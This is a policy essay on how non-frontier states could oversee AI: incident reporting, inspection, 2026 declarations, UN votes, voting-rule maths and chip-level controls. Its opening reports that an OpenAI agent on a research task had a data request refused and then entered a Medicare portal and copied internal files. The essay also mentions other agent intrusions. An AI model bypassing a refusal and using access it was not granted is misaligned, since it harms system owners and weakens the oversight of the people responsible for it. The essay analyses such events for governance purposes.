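In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when its request for data was refused. It then got into an old portal belonging to Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). The agent copied internal files and unpublished health statistics, which were totals rather than individual records. The government believes that it reached no personal data.

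The harm was slight, but the case is in one way more worrying than the hacking tests of the same summer. People told the models in those tests to break into something, whereas this agent had an ordinary research task and bypassed a refusal in order to finish it.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the access to the Medicare portal occurred on 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). OpenAI discovered it 54 days later, on 11 August, while reviewing what its models had done during training. It first told the Australian government 30 days after that, on 10 September, by emailing a generic address that security researchers use to report flaws and that officials reportedly check once a day.

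The message then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament. Albanese told the public on 23 September, while in New York for the UN General Assembly. He called the incident unacceptable and ordered an urgent review.

In October a parliamentary committee in Sydney questioned the companies. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, admitted that the company's response had not been good enough. He said OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm that sounds if one uses the internet in an unexpected way. He said this helped OpenAI give a faster warning in a later case, when it told the New South Wales government within 48 hours that an agent had improperly accessed one of the state's systems. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, testified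 that his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites.

At the hearing, OpenAI and Anthropic both conceded that reporting such incidents was at their own discretion, and both said they would welcome a legal duty to report, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*.

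In November, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all of the review's 15-plus recommendations. Companies will have to report misbehaving models and cyber incidents immediately. A new regulator will check safety measures, evaluate models independently and fine companies that break the rules. The plan also requires open models to be assessed, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. In September a minister hoped to introduce legislation before the end of the year, but by November the government planned to introduce it in 2027.

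### What a reporting duty would have changed

If Australian law had required OpenAI to report the access within 48 hours of discovering it, the email would have arrived by 13 August, four weeks earlier than it did. Services Australia could then have closed the old portal, searched its logs and warned other agencies. By September the authorities knew of at least four cases in which OpenAI's agents had got into Australian government sites. A warning in August might have prevented any that came after it.

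A duty to report would not have helped during the first 54 days, because OpenAI had not yet noticed anything to report. The real-time monitoring Kwon described would have mattered more. With that monitoring and a 48-hour reporting deadline, the Australian government might have heard in June.

The government was responsible for the nine days after the email. A duty to report works only if someone competent receives the report, and many excluded states have fewer officials to do this than Australia. They could still name a contact who can be reached by telephone, at almost no cost.

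The Australian government's statement on its plan set no deadlines and did not define when a model counts as out of control, according to Infobae. Even with a law in place, a company that classifies its own incidents keeps much of its discretion. If an agent does no visible damage, the developer may be the only one who knows there was anything to report.

Australia can require AI developers to notify it when their agents enter its systems because OpenAI and Anthropic want to do business there. Bolivia could pass the same law, but it would struggle to enforce it against a company with no office and few paying customers in the country. An American law that required developers to notify any government whose systems their agents enter would cover both countries. Congress would also find this much easier to accept than foreign inspectors, since the law would only require companies to tell victims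 what happened to them.

### The atomic agency's board and inspectors

Diplomats' main model for inspection is the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion article in The Indian Express, proposes a similar system that would cover only the most capable AI and rely on monitoring computing power.

States that do not build frontier AI would have good reason to want an AI oversight body with a board like the International Atomic Energy Agency's. Thirteen of that board's 35 seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's full membership elects the other 22 members. Costa Rica, which has no nuclear power stations, has served on the board. The board takes most decisions by majority and no member has a veto, so the United States can lose a vote. If a state breaks its agreement with the agency, the board can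 report it to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members do have vetoes.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency have considerable formal powers. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state without nuclear weapons must declare its nuclear material and let inspectors check it. It should also give the agency the design of a new facility as soon as it decides to build one. The rough equivalent for AI would be notice of a training run. Inspectors weigh material, take samples, and install seals and cameras.

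International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors can do little against a government that refuses to cooperate. In 1992 their samples showed that North Korea had given a false account of its plutonium. North Korea denied them access to two suspect sites the next year and expelled them for the last time in 2009, after it had tested a bomb. States can also reject individual inspectors, as Iran did with several experienced ones in 2023.

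For excluded states, the larger problem is that nuclear inspectors have limited access in the states that have nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states admit them only to civilian sites that those governments list. India, Pakistan and Israel accept inspection of particular facilities, while North Korea accepts none. An AI agency on the same terms would check that Kenya was not secretly training a frontier model but would not inspect the laboratories in California and Hangzhou. It would enforce the two-tier regime for the permitted states, even though the complaint against that regime is that those states create the danger.

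Inspecting AI is technically harder than inspecting nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and an inspector can weigh plutonium. An AI inspector could count chips and read electricity meters, and a data center that draws as much power as a city is hard to hide. But she could not tell from the meter what the chips were computing. To find out, she would need training records, which contain the secrets a developer most wants to protect, and she might come from a country whose intelligence services want those secrets. A finished model is easier to hide than plutonium, because it fits on a few hard drives and anyone who has it can copy it.

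### What governments put on the table in autumn 2026

Three arrangements from that autumn dealt directly with frontier risk. The prime minister of Norway and the president of Finland launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September. After Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the United States and China agreed to alert each other to serious AI incidents. On 9 November, France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Declaration.

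The table compares what each offers, based on the texts of *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) and the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), and on press accounts of the US–China channel.

| Part of oversight | Call for Control | US–China channel | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of training runs | None | None | None |
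| Incident reports | Governments should share reports of serious incidents | Each government alerts the other | A commitment to share information, with no mechanism yet |
| Independent evaluators | Mandatory testing before release, with "sufficient access" | None | Developers support it "where appropriate" |
| Inspection | States should explore an institution that could "enable verification" | None | None by foreign governments |
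| Meeting at a threshold | The same institution would convene states | None | None |

The Call goes furthest, covering four of the five parts of oversight. Leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed it, including Albanese, two days before he told Australians about the Medicare portal. Its signatories also ask that countries in all regions have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. But almost none of the companies that would have to comply are in the signatories' jurisdictions. The signatories can only ask those companies to accept mandatory tests and ask other UN members to "explore" creating an institution, so an excluded state gains no rights by signing.

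AI developers did sign the Paris Declaration. The Dutch government lists nine companies as signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, and nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and Britain. The day after the meeting, Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six states and ten companies, without Japan, Sierra Leone or Britain but with the Japanese company Sakana AI. The US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions, but his government did not sign, nor did China, Google or Meta.

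The developers promised to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to maintain ways of shutting models down, even during training and internal use. The shutdown promise covers a real danger, since the Medicare agent ran on a model that OpenAI was using internally. The promise about evaluators is weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that now gives testers a week could keep its promise without ever giving them more time. The signatories would also explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents "would help".

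CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. The criticism seems right, since the declaration names no one to check whether the companies comply and sets no penalty if they don't. Its most interesting line for an excluded state is the governments' recognition that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. A treaty on liability could give a foreign victim a claim, but in the same sentence the governments present legal certainty for AI companies as a purpose of clarifying the law.

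Both documents could still be of some use in negotiations, or in court as evidence of the care that states owe each other. A company that has publicly promised a shutdown mechanism will also find it harder to justify not having one.

The US–China channel connects the two governments that matter most, but excluded states have no part in it. It would help most in a crisis, when either government might mistake a runaway AI agent for an attack. The Jakarta Post's contributor observes that the channel includes no shared standards, reporting thresholds or binding restraints, and that ASEAN has no seat. The two governments planned another bilateral dialogue for November. They might discuss an agent loose in an Indonesian bank, but neither has promised to contact Indonesia about it.

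### The American case against global governance

Excluded states also took the matter to the Security Council. On 23 September, France used its presidency to hold the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France argued that AI makes dangerous biological, chemical and cyber expertise easier to obtain, which would bring AI within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned the Council about the AI their companies were building.

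The meeting was a briefing, so it gave states no new rights. In principle the Council could order states to report incidents or admit inspectors, but such an order would need the consent of both the United States and China.

The United States looks unlikely to consent to oversight by other states. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump had promised the General Assembly that he would oppose any "globalist scheme of control", as The Irish Times reports.

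The US government had made its case more fully when it opposed a much weaker body, a scientific panel of 40 experts. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, along with an annual Global Dialogue on AI governance, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The panel reviews existing research and has no authority to demand unpublished data. The Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The United States objected "with sovereignty in mind", according to a United Nations record of the session. Lauren Lovelace of the US mission said that the panel went well beyond what the UN was authorised and able to do, and that the UN should not dictate AI governance, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S.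 Votes 'No'*.

On this view, the American government answers to its own voters for what American companies do, and the UN lacks both the authority and the skill to oversee those companies instead. International rules, it holds, would slow the United States, which leads in AI and has nothing to gain from letting others inspect its laboratories. After meeting Xi, Trump said, "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot." He prefers self-regulation, and days after the summit six American companies agreed to a voluntary accord on monitoring their models, with outside auditors and oversight by independent board members. Trump called the pledges "morally binding".

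There are good reasons for caution about UN inspection. The UN employs few people who could evaluate a frontier model, and an inspector who leaked a training method could spread the capability that excluded states fear. These reasons hardly apply to incident reports. If OpenAI had told the Australian government in August that an agent had copied files from an Australian server, it would have given nothing useful to a rival. Sovereignty is also an awkward argument for the home state of a company whose agent has entered another government's computers. The accord's auditors may well make American laboratories safer, but the pledges give foreign governments no right to see what the auditors find.

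### What China supports

China's position is more favourable to the UN. At the same Security Council meeting, Ambassador Fu Cong called for a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". He also attacked "exclusive small circles" in technology, meaning Pax Silica, an American project to make Western supply chains for chips and AI less dependent on China. Beijing has proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, and The Indian Express notes that many poorer countries find the offer attractive.

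A state can support a UN role without accepting oversight. China signed neither the Call nor the Paris Declaration. Fu asked for coordination of strategies and standards, and for each country to be free to choose its suppliers. None of this would give a foreign evaluator access to a laboratory in Hangzhou. A framework that requires consensus would also let either China or the United States block any rule it disliked.

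States that do not build frontier AI need any system of oversight to include China. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, and businesses across Asia, Africa and Latin America use them. A system that covered only American companies would miss models that these states' citizens use every day.

### The vote in the Second Committee

In late November the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. These figures come from a UN press release summarised in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russian reports give 42 abstentions. The UN's figure brings the total to 183, which fits better with the 183 or 184 states that voted on two other texts in the same batch.

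Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored Russia's draft UN resolution on AI, and Brazil, China and India voted for it, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss AI in development, and support the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) adds that the draft opposes the monopolisation of AI by a small group of countries and corporations, and excludes military uses.

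The draft is mainly about who gets to use and develop AI, so the 79 votes should not be counted as votes for oversight of frontier laboratories. Cuba, for instance, argued that poorer countries need a meaningful role in creating the technology as well as in setting its rules. This is the older complaint about unequal access, and a state that wants to build AI may dislike strict controls on builders.

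The 57 states that voted against the draft had different reasons for doing so. The United States objected that it favoured particular technologies. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Ireland, on behalf of the European Union, complained that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process before talks on it had begun. Britain pointed to the lack of consensus. Canada and Norway had signed a call for a new international institution on AI two months before voting against the draft, so they presumably cared about who had written it as well as what it said.

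Zambia said it abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part properly in the next Global Dialogue. The Dialogue lasts up to two days a year and moves from Geneva in 2026 to New York in 2027, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. A government that can't pay for the flights or for someone who understands the subject can make little use of its right to be heard there.

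India voted for the Russian draft but did not sign the Call in September. An Indian Express contributor who advises on defence and technology policy thinks India should join any open framework but make its support for oversight conditional on fair access to computing power and models. He also wants India to seek a seat in any incident-reporting system, because harm that starts elsewhere will reach Indian markets. Singapore, which signed the Call, has asked the UN to consider a framework convention on AI safeguards, like the one on climate change.

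The full General Assembly was due to take up the Russian draft resolution in December. Such resolutions are recommendations, so its adoption would not require any developer to disclose anything.

### Where a right to know already exists

The scientific panel comes closest to serving every state equally. It has already published a brief on misbehaving AI agents that describes the Hugging Face break-in. Like the UN radiation committee set up in 1955, it can make a danger harder to deny. But the committee's member states could measure fallout in their own soil and milk without relying on the states testing nuclear weapons. The panel depends on what companies and evaluators disclose, because most evidence about an AI system is on its developer's servers.

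Enforceable rights to information have come from domestic law. The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will use more than 10²⁵ operations in training. The developer of such a model must also report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to a model for evaluation and to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Most EU members build no frontier AI, so the Act almost fully qualifies as oversight by excluded states. It also provides notice of large training runs, which all three of the autumn's arrangements lack.

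The EU AI Act applies to models that developers put on the European market, so a company that trains a model and uses it only inside its own laboratory may have no obligations under it, even though the model could escape. A developer could also withdraw from Europe if the rules became too burdensome. It would lose a great deal of revenue, so the threat of withdrawal is less credible against the EU than against a small market such as Zambia.

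A small state could benefit from the EU's position without having a market as large. The Commission could share what it learns about dangerous models, and the African Union or ASEAN could adopt common rules for a combined market that developers would not want to lose. Either arrangement would need officials who can understand the reports and governments willing to exclude a popular product. Neither would constrain a laboratory whose government kept its most capable model off the market for military reasons.

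## Giving excluded states a veto

A veto would let excluded states stop a developer, whereas under oversight alone the developer can carry on after any objection. The argument that a developer should not be the sole judge of the danger it imposes supports sharing the decision, but it leaves open which steps need approval and how many states have to give it.

### What to block, and who may block it

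States that vote before a training run can stop a dangerous model from being built, but they have little evidence because the model can't be tested yet. Waiting until just before release gives them test results, but by then thieves or the developer's own staff may already be using the model.

Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), inspectors must approve in writing any training run above a certain amount of computation. The inspectors, some of whom represent the United States, also check that the run's code uses only techniques from an approved list. If monitoring then reveals worrying abilities, a technical body can pause the run until it decides that continuing is safe. Such a scheme would give excluded states a veto only if their own inspectors also had to approve the run.

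States could also vote on safety rules instead of individual runs. That would take far fewer votes, but a veto over rule changes can work against the people at risk. If every state must agree to a change, Bolivia can block a laxer rule, but the United States can also block a stricter one.

The veto could belong to each state, to regional blocs such as ASEAN or the African Union, or to a minority of a certain size. For example, if 15 of 20 states must approve a project, it takes six to block it.

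### What each extra consent costs

The American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed this choice in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They imagine a person choosing a voting rule before she knows which decisions will come up. She faces external costs, the harm she expects from decisions that go against her. These are highest if any one member can act for the whole group, and they fall to zero under unanimity, since she would never agree to her own loss. She also faces decision costs, the time and effort of reaching agreement, which rise with the number of people who must agree. The best rule for her is the one that minimises the sum of the two costs.

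Bargaining makes decision costs rise steeply near unanimity. If 15 of 20 members must agree and one asks for too much, the others can turn to someone else. If all 20 must agree, no member can be replaced, so each can demand the entire gain in exchange for its consent. Buchanan and Tullock thought that large groups would then hardly ever agree. They counted the agreements that never happen as part of decision costs, which would include a cure lost because of one state's veto.

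They recommended different rules for different decisions. They expected a person to insist on something close to unanimity for decisions that could do her severe harm. In their example, a town may require nearly all the neighbours to agree before a landowner changes how a plot is used. A chance of extinction is far worse than an ugly building next door, which favours a strict rule for frontier AI. But refusing an AI project might also lead to deaths, which refusing a building permit seldom does.

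### Twenty governments vote

Suppose 20 states vote independently on each project. Each approves a safe project with probability 0.95 and a dangerous one with probability 0.5. If *p* is the chance that a state approves, all 20 approve with probability *p*²⁰. The chance that at least *k* approve is

Σ C(20, j) pʲ (1 − p)²⁰⁻ʲ, added up from j = k to j = 20

where C(20, j) is the number of ways to pick *j* states out of 20.

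| Approvals required | Chance that a safe project passes | Chance that a dangerous project passes |
|---|---|---|
| 11 of 20 | Over 99.9% | 41% |
| 15 of 20 | Over 99.9% | 2% |
| 18 of 20 | 92% | 0.02% |
| 20 of 20 | 36% | About 1 in a million |

If 20 states were each free to go ahead on their own judgment, with no voting rule, the dangerous project would almost certainly happen. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse* that such projects go ahead too often even if every agent means well, because only one has to misjudge the danger. Giving each state a veto reverses the bias, and the most pessimistic state then decides.

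A voting threshold well short of unanimity provides most of the protection. Suppose developers propose 90 safe projects and 10 dangerous ones. A 15-of-20 rule approves practically all the safe projects and, on average, 0.2 of the dangerous ones. An 18-of-20 rule blocks about 7 safe projects and approves only 0.002 dangerous ones. Unanimity blocks another 51 safe projects and can prevent at most the remaining 0.002 dangerous ones. Someone should prefer 18 to 15 if approving a dangerous project is more than about 33 times as bad as losing a safe one. She should prefer unanimity to 18 only if she thinks it is over 25,000 times as bad, as some people would with human extinction at stake.

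Unanimity also gets much harder with more voters. If all 193 UN members had to approve, a safe project would pass about once in 20,000 attempts. The weakness of the 15-of-20 rule is that a developer may resubmit a rejected project. Over ten fresh votes, a dangerous project would have a 19% chance of passing at least once, so the rule would need to stop developers from resubmitting nearly unchanged projects.

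The required majority can also follow from how much worse it is to do too much than too little. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, worked this out for geoengineering, in which a single state could cheaply cool the planet for everyone by putting reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. Suppose each unit of cooling beyond what a person wants harms her by λ, and each unit short of it harms her by 1 − λ. If a fraction *F* of people already have all they want, a small increase harms them by λ*F* in total and benefits the rest by (1 − λ)(1 − *F*). The benefit exceeds the harm only if 1 − *F* is greater than λ, so an increase makes sense only if more than a share λ of voters want it.

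Weitzman suggested treating too much geoengineering as three times as bad as too little. That sets λ, the share of votes needed for approval, at three-quarters, or 15 of 20 states. If approving a bad AI project were more than 19 times as bad as rejecting a good one, λ would exceed 0.95 and all 20 states would have to agree. Under Weitzman's scheme, a quarter of the votes is enough to reduce the cooling again. Similarly, an AI run would need approval from 15 states, but any five could stop it later.

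The model assumes that harm grows steadily with each extra unit, which suits temperature better than extinction risk. Weitzman called his proposal almost surely naive, because international votes have rarely been binding.

### Blocs, bribes and borrowed judgments

Real governments don't vote independently. If the 20 states vote as four blocs of five, the 15-of-20 rule requires three of the four blocs to agree. With the same probabilities, a dangerous project then passes 31% of the time, up from 2%. Under unanimity, a dangerous project passes 6% of the time, while a safe project's chances rise from 36% to 81%. Blocs make agreement easier because fewer separate judgments are needed.

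States may also rely on the same evidence, because few excluded states have their own evaluators and all 20 might read one institute's report. Suppose the institute misses the danger one time in ten, and each state that reads a reassuring report approves with probability 0.95. A dangerous project then passes 12% of the time under the 15-of-20 rule and 3.6% of the time under unanimity, still far more often than one in a million.

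Requiring unanimity can even encourage carelessness. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, modelled juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others have voted to convict, so she may treat their votes as strong evidence of guilt and ignore her own doubts. If all the jurors reason this way, they may convict innocent people quite often. Likewise, a government might approve a training run despite its doubts, assuming that 19 others have found it safe.

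A developer's home state could buy votes with loans, chips or military aid. If it secures five of the 20 votes, a dangerous project needs ten of the other 15, and its chance of passing rises from 2% to 15%. With ten votes secured, the chance is 62%, but it would be only about 1 in 1,000 if unanimity were required, because one honest refusal would block the project. Bribery is therefore a reason to require more consents. However, *When Consensus Acquits* points out that unanimous agreement is less trustworthy when someone may have captured the voters. A unanimous yes from 20 governments that all depend on American chips might reflect only that dependence.

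The risk of extortion is a reason to require fewer approvals. Suppose each state has a 10% chance of withholding approval of a safe project in the hope of an unrelated favour, such as debt relief. A unanimity rule would then approve only 4% of safe projects, while the 15-of-20 rule would still approve 94%.

Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, conclude that every major voting system is unsatisfactory, because it is hard to protect members' legitimate interests while allowing efficient decisions. They favour quadratic voting in theory. Members buy votes on the issues they care about most, and the price is the square of the number bought, so ten votes cost 100 times as much as one. If states paid in money, the permitted states could outbid nearly everyone, so each state would have to receive an equal budget of voting credits instead.

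### Chips that several governments must approve

Any voting rule also needs the losing side to comply. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* argues that unanimity is popular because nobody can force a sovereign state to follow a collective decision. When an organisation acts only if all its members agree, no member has to do anything it voted against. A veto over training runs lacks this advantage, because a state that wants a run must give it up when another state blocks it.

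One proposal is to build compliance into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a small security processor that would sit beside each AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor would check what the chip was doing and enforce agreed rules without revealing the developer's secrets.

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) explain how governments could share control of these processors. The manufacturer would set up each processor to recognise the digital signatures of a few approvers, each a major state or group of states. The processor would accept new rules only if every approver had signed them. Each set of rules would expire, perhaps after three months, so nobody could keep using an old version. Smaller states could act together as one approver, which might give excluded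 states a veto.

The strength of that veto depends on what happens when the approvers disagree. In the basic version, a majority of them can extend the current rules, so a single approver can block a change but can't stop work that those rules allow. Aarne and Petrie point out that the approver most willing to take risks would therefore set the limit, since no new restriction could pass without its signature. In another version, nobody can extend the rules, so any approver can stop the work by refusing to sign.

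They think that second version may be desirable. AI development could then go ahead only with the consent of all major stakeholders, which might be justified given its "global and potentially existential implications for humanity". But they expect major states to reject any arrangement that could keep them out of frontier research indefinitely.

Fallback rules would make such a veto less drastic. When the current rules expired, a chip would return to a stricter basic set instead of shutting down completely. Small computing jobs would always remain possible, and chips that serve customers could keep running approved models. A hospital in Jakarta could keep using its diagnostic software while frontier research stopped. Aarne and Petrie compare the fallback to a bill of rights, but they think it would be very hard to build into early versions.

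Frequent expiry also risks unintended interruptions. If three approvers each sign 95% of renewals on time and there are four renewals a year, the chips would run for a whole year without interruption only 54% of the time. With 20 approvers, that falls to less than 2%. A coup or a lost key could have the same effect as a deliberate veto.

Engineers are far from ready to build any of this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds no prototype of multi-party approval for training runs, and lists open questions such as who holds the keys, who gets to sign and what happens if a signatory doesn't respond. Existing chips would still work without the new processors. A state that secretly defeated the protection on its own chips could also pull ahead by refusing to approve training on everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie propose taking about one device in 1,000 from the factory for detailed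 testing, but this would have only a 63% chance of catching even one device from a batch of 1,000 altered ones.

### The veto hidden in the supply chain

A few excluded states already have something like a veto, because no country can make frontier chips alone. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the lithography machines that TSMC uses to print the most advanced chips in Taiwan, and South Korean companies make much of the high-speed memory used with them. Bennett School (2026) describes ASML's machines as a potential weapon for cutting any country off from advanced chips, and Chatham House recommends that middle powers gain influence by becoming indispensable in one part of the supply chain.

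Withholding chipmaking machines is a slow and crude way to block training runs, and the Dutch government could not use it to stop a particular run that alarmed it. The United States would keep the chips it has, and chip factories would keep the machines they have installed. The resulting chip shortage would grow over several years and affect hospitals and weather forecasters as well as frontier laboratories.

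Because the same machines contain American components, Washington has what ORF America's *Beyond ASML* calls a "regulatory veto" over Dutch exports, which it has used to keep ASML's best machines out of China. The Netherlands also restricted sales of some older ASML machines to China during talks between 2022 and 2024, which *Challenges to Chokepoints* discusses. That paper adds that nobody has tested how far middle powers can use positions like the Dutch one against a leading power. In this case, the United States, which can buy the machines, got the Netherlands to act against China.

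A permitted state can also retaliate. In June 2026, as Brookings recounts, an American directive required Anthropic to bar foreigners from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. A supplier that depends on American AI, or in Taiwan's case on American help against an invasion, has a lot to lose from a confrontation. Suppliers' leverage may also weaken over time, since China is investing heavily in alternatives to ASML's machines.

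Forethought suggests that middle powers could eventually go further and demand kill switches on American data centres in return for chips. They worry that a United States with superintelligence might no longer need its suppliers and could break its promises to them. A kill switch would work much faster than an embargo and would cover chips already in use. But Forethought expects the demand to become realistic only after governments recognise how much power advanced AI confers. Even then, the Netherlands and South Korea would hold the switches, and Bolivia would depend on them to use the veto well on its behalf.

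### One government against billions

The most serious objection to a veto is that one government could deny the benefits of AI to billions of people. It might do so out of spite, or because it feared that a cure or a cheap source of energy would weaken its own exports. If 20 states voted on a safe project every six months, and each vote was independent of earlier ones, requiring unanimity would delay the project by about 11 months on average. But a government with a fixed reason to refuse could block it indefinitely.

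Supporters of a veto can reply that deadlock over AI need not leave a danger in place, as it does when climate talks fail and countries go on emitting. If training runs require approval, a run doesn't start when the vote on it fails. People keep the AI they already have, and the developer can return with better precautions.

A veto works for new models but less well for systems already in use. If a released model has a dangerous flaw and every state must agree to the repair, a deadlock leaves the flaw in place. To avoid this, the rules could require many states to agree before permitting something new but only a few to restrict something already in use, as Weitzman's rules do.

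Critics of Buchanan complain that unanimity favours the existing arrangement and those who like it. Munger and Vanberg, in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo* (2021), take the complaint seriously but answer that the critics then need some standard other than agreement for judging which arrangements are legitimate. With frontier AI, what counts as the existing arrangement is also in dispute. A government in Lima may say it is today's set of models, while a company with a half-built data centre will say it is steady progress. The side whose description goes into the treaty will need far fewer votes to get its way.

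A veto that only delays a project would limit the damage from an unjustified refusal. Britain's House of Lords can delay most laws for about a year, after which the elected chamber can pass them anyway. A one-year veto over training runs would give excluded states time to study the evidence and would reduce what they could demand in return for their consent. But a developer could wait out the year, so the veto would help only if that was long enough to find any serious problem or persuade others to object.

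### The Security Council's veto

The states that would most need restraining hold the veto at the UN Security Council. Each of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can block any substantive resolution, and when the Council is deadlocked, a powerful state can carry on with what it was doing. Giving excluded states a veto would give the people at risk the power to block, so a deadlock would stop whoever is building the AI.

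The five permanent members of the UN Security Council got their veto because the UN could not have worked without them. In 1945 Australia led an attempt by smaller countries to narrow the veto, but the great powers made clear that they would not accept a UN on those terms. Most states excluded from AI development have less leverage than the great powers had then, because the AI laboratories can operate without them. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea come closest to being indispensable.

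The United States and China would almost certainly demand vetoes of their own in any body that approved training runs. If no run could proceed without approval, each could block the other's projects and would have a strong motive to do so. If both refused every request from the other, frontier development would stop, even if neither had agreed to a ban.

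## A binding halt that applies to every state

Supporters of a binding halt want to stop frontier development in every country at once. If the United States and China could each veto training runs, their rivalry might also stop it, but unintentionally.

The argument for a binding halt starts from the danger that a two-tier regime leaves in place, such as the 9.75% risk in the earlier example of two builders. If nobody may impose such a risk on people who haven't agreed to it, nobody should build, and without builders the risk from building falls to zero. A halt would also seem to end the inequality between the tiers, since a company in California would face the same limits as one in Lima.

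Premise 1, that the permitted states create most of the remaining risk, is a reason to stop those states but not to bind India or Bolivia. The reason to bind every state is that if only the leaders stopped, others would probably take their place. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the American non-profit where Yudkowsky and Soares work, wrote the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI estimates that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next contender would probably need a couple of years.

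Some AI developers also make their restraint conditional on everyone else's. According to Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed.

### What would end the halt

The more important difference between proposals to halt AI development is what would allow it to resume, not whether campaigners call them bans, pauses or moratoriums. A permanent ban would never allow development to resume. Senator Bernie Sanders and his allies proposed such a ban on superintelligence in a September 2026 bill (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

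MIRI wants a halt that lasts until developers can proceed safely, which it thinks could take decades. It suggests several conditions for lifting the halt. Researchers would need a several-year record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Experts would have to agree that the methods work on superintelligence, and governments would need strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored development project.

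The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement requires public support as well as scientific agreement on safety. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures, according to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. His description covers the safety condition but leaves out public support, which people could withhold even if every expert thought a system safe.

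| Kind of halt | What it needs from the numbered argument | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Premise 2, and a stronger premise 4: neither consent nor any benefit could ever justify the risk | Premise 3, because later consent would change nothing |
| Halt until safety is shown | Premises 2 and 4, and a standard for how safe is safe enough | Premise 3, because consent would not lift the halt |
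| Halt until there is broad consent | Premises 2, 3 and 4, and a rule for whose consent counts | Agreement on the size of the risk |

All of them also need the part of premise 5 that entitles people to an end of the activity.

A permanent ban is the hardest kind of halt to defend on these premises, because under Premise 4 a risk is wrong to impose only if it lacks both consent and an adequate justification, and either might exist in 2060. A halt until safety is shown fits the premises better, but experts in the United States and China could declare a system safe without asking anyone in Peru. A halt until there is broad consent most directly addresses the complaint about having no say, though people could consent to a system that then kills them.

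The proposals also differ in how much they would stop. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, wants governments to ban superintelligence but let other AI development continue. MIRI doubts that anyone can tell before a training run whether it will produce something dangerous, so its draft would stop all frontier training.

### What MIRI's draft would forbid

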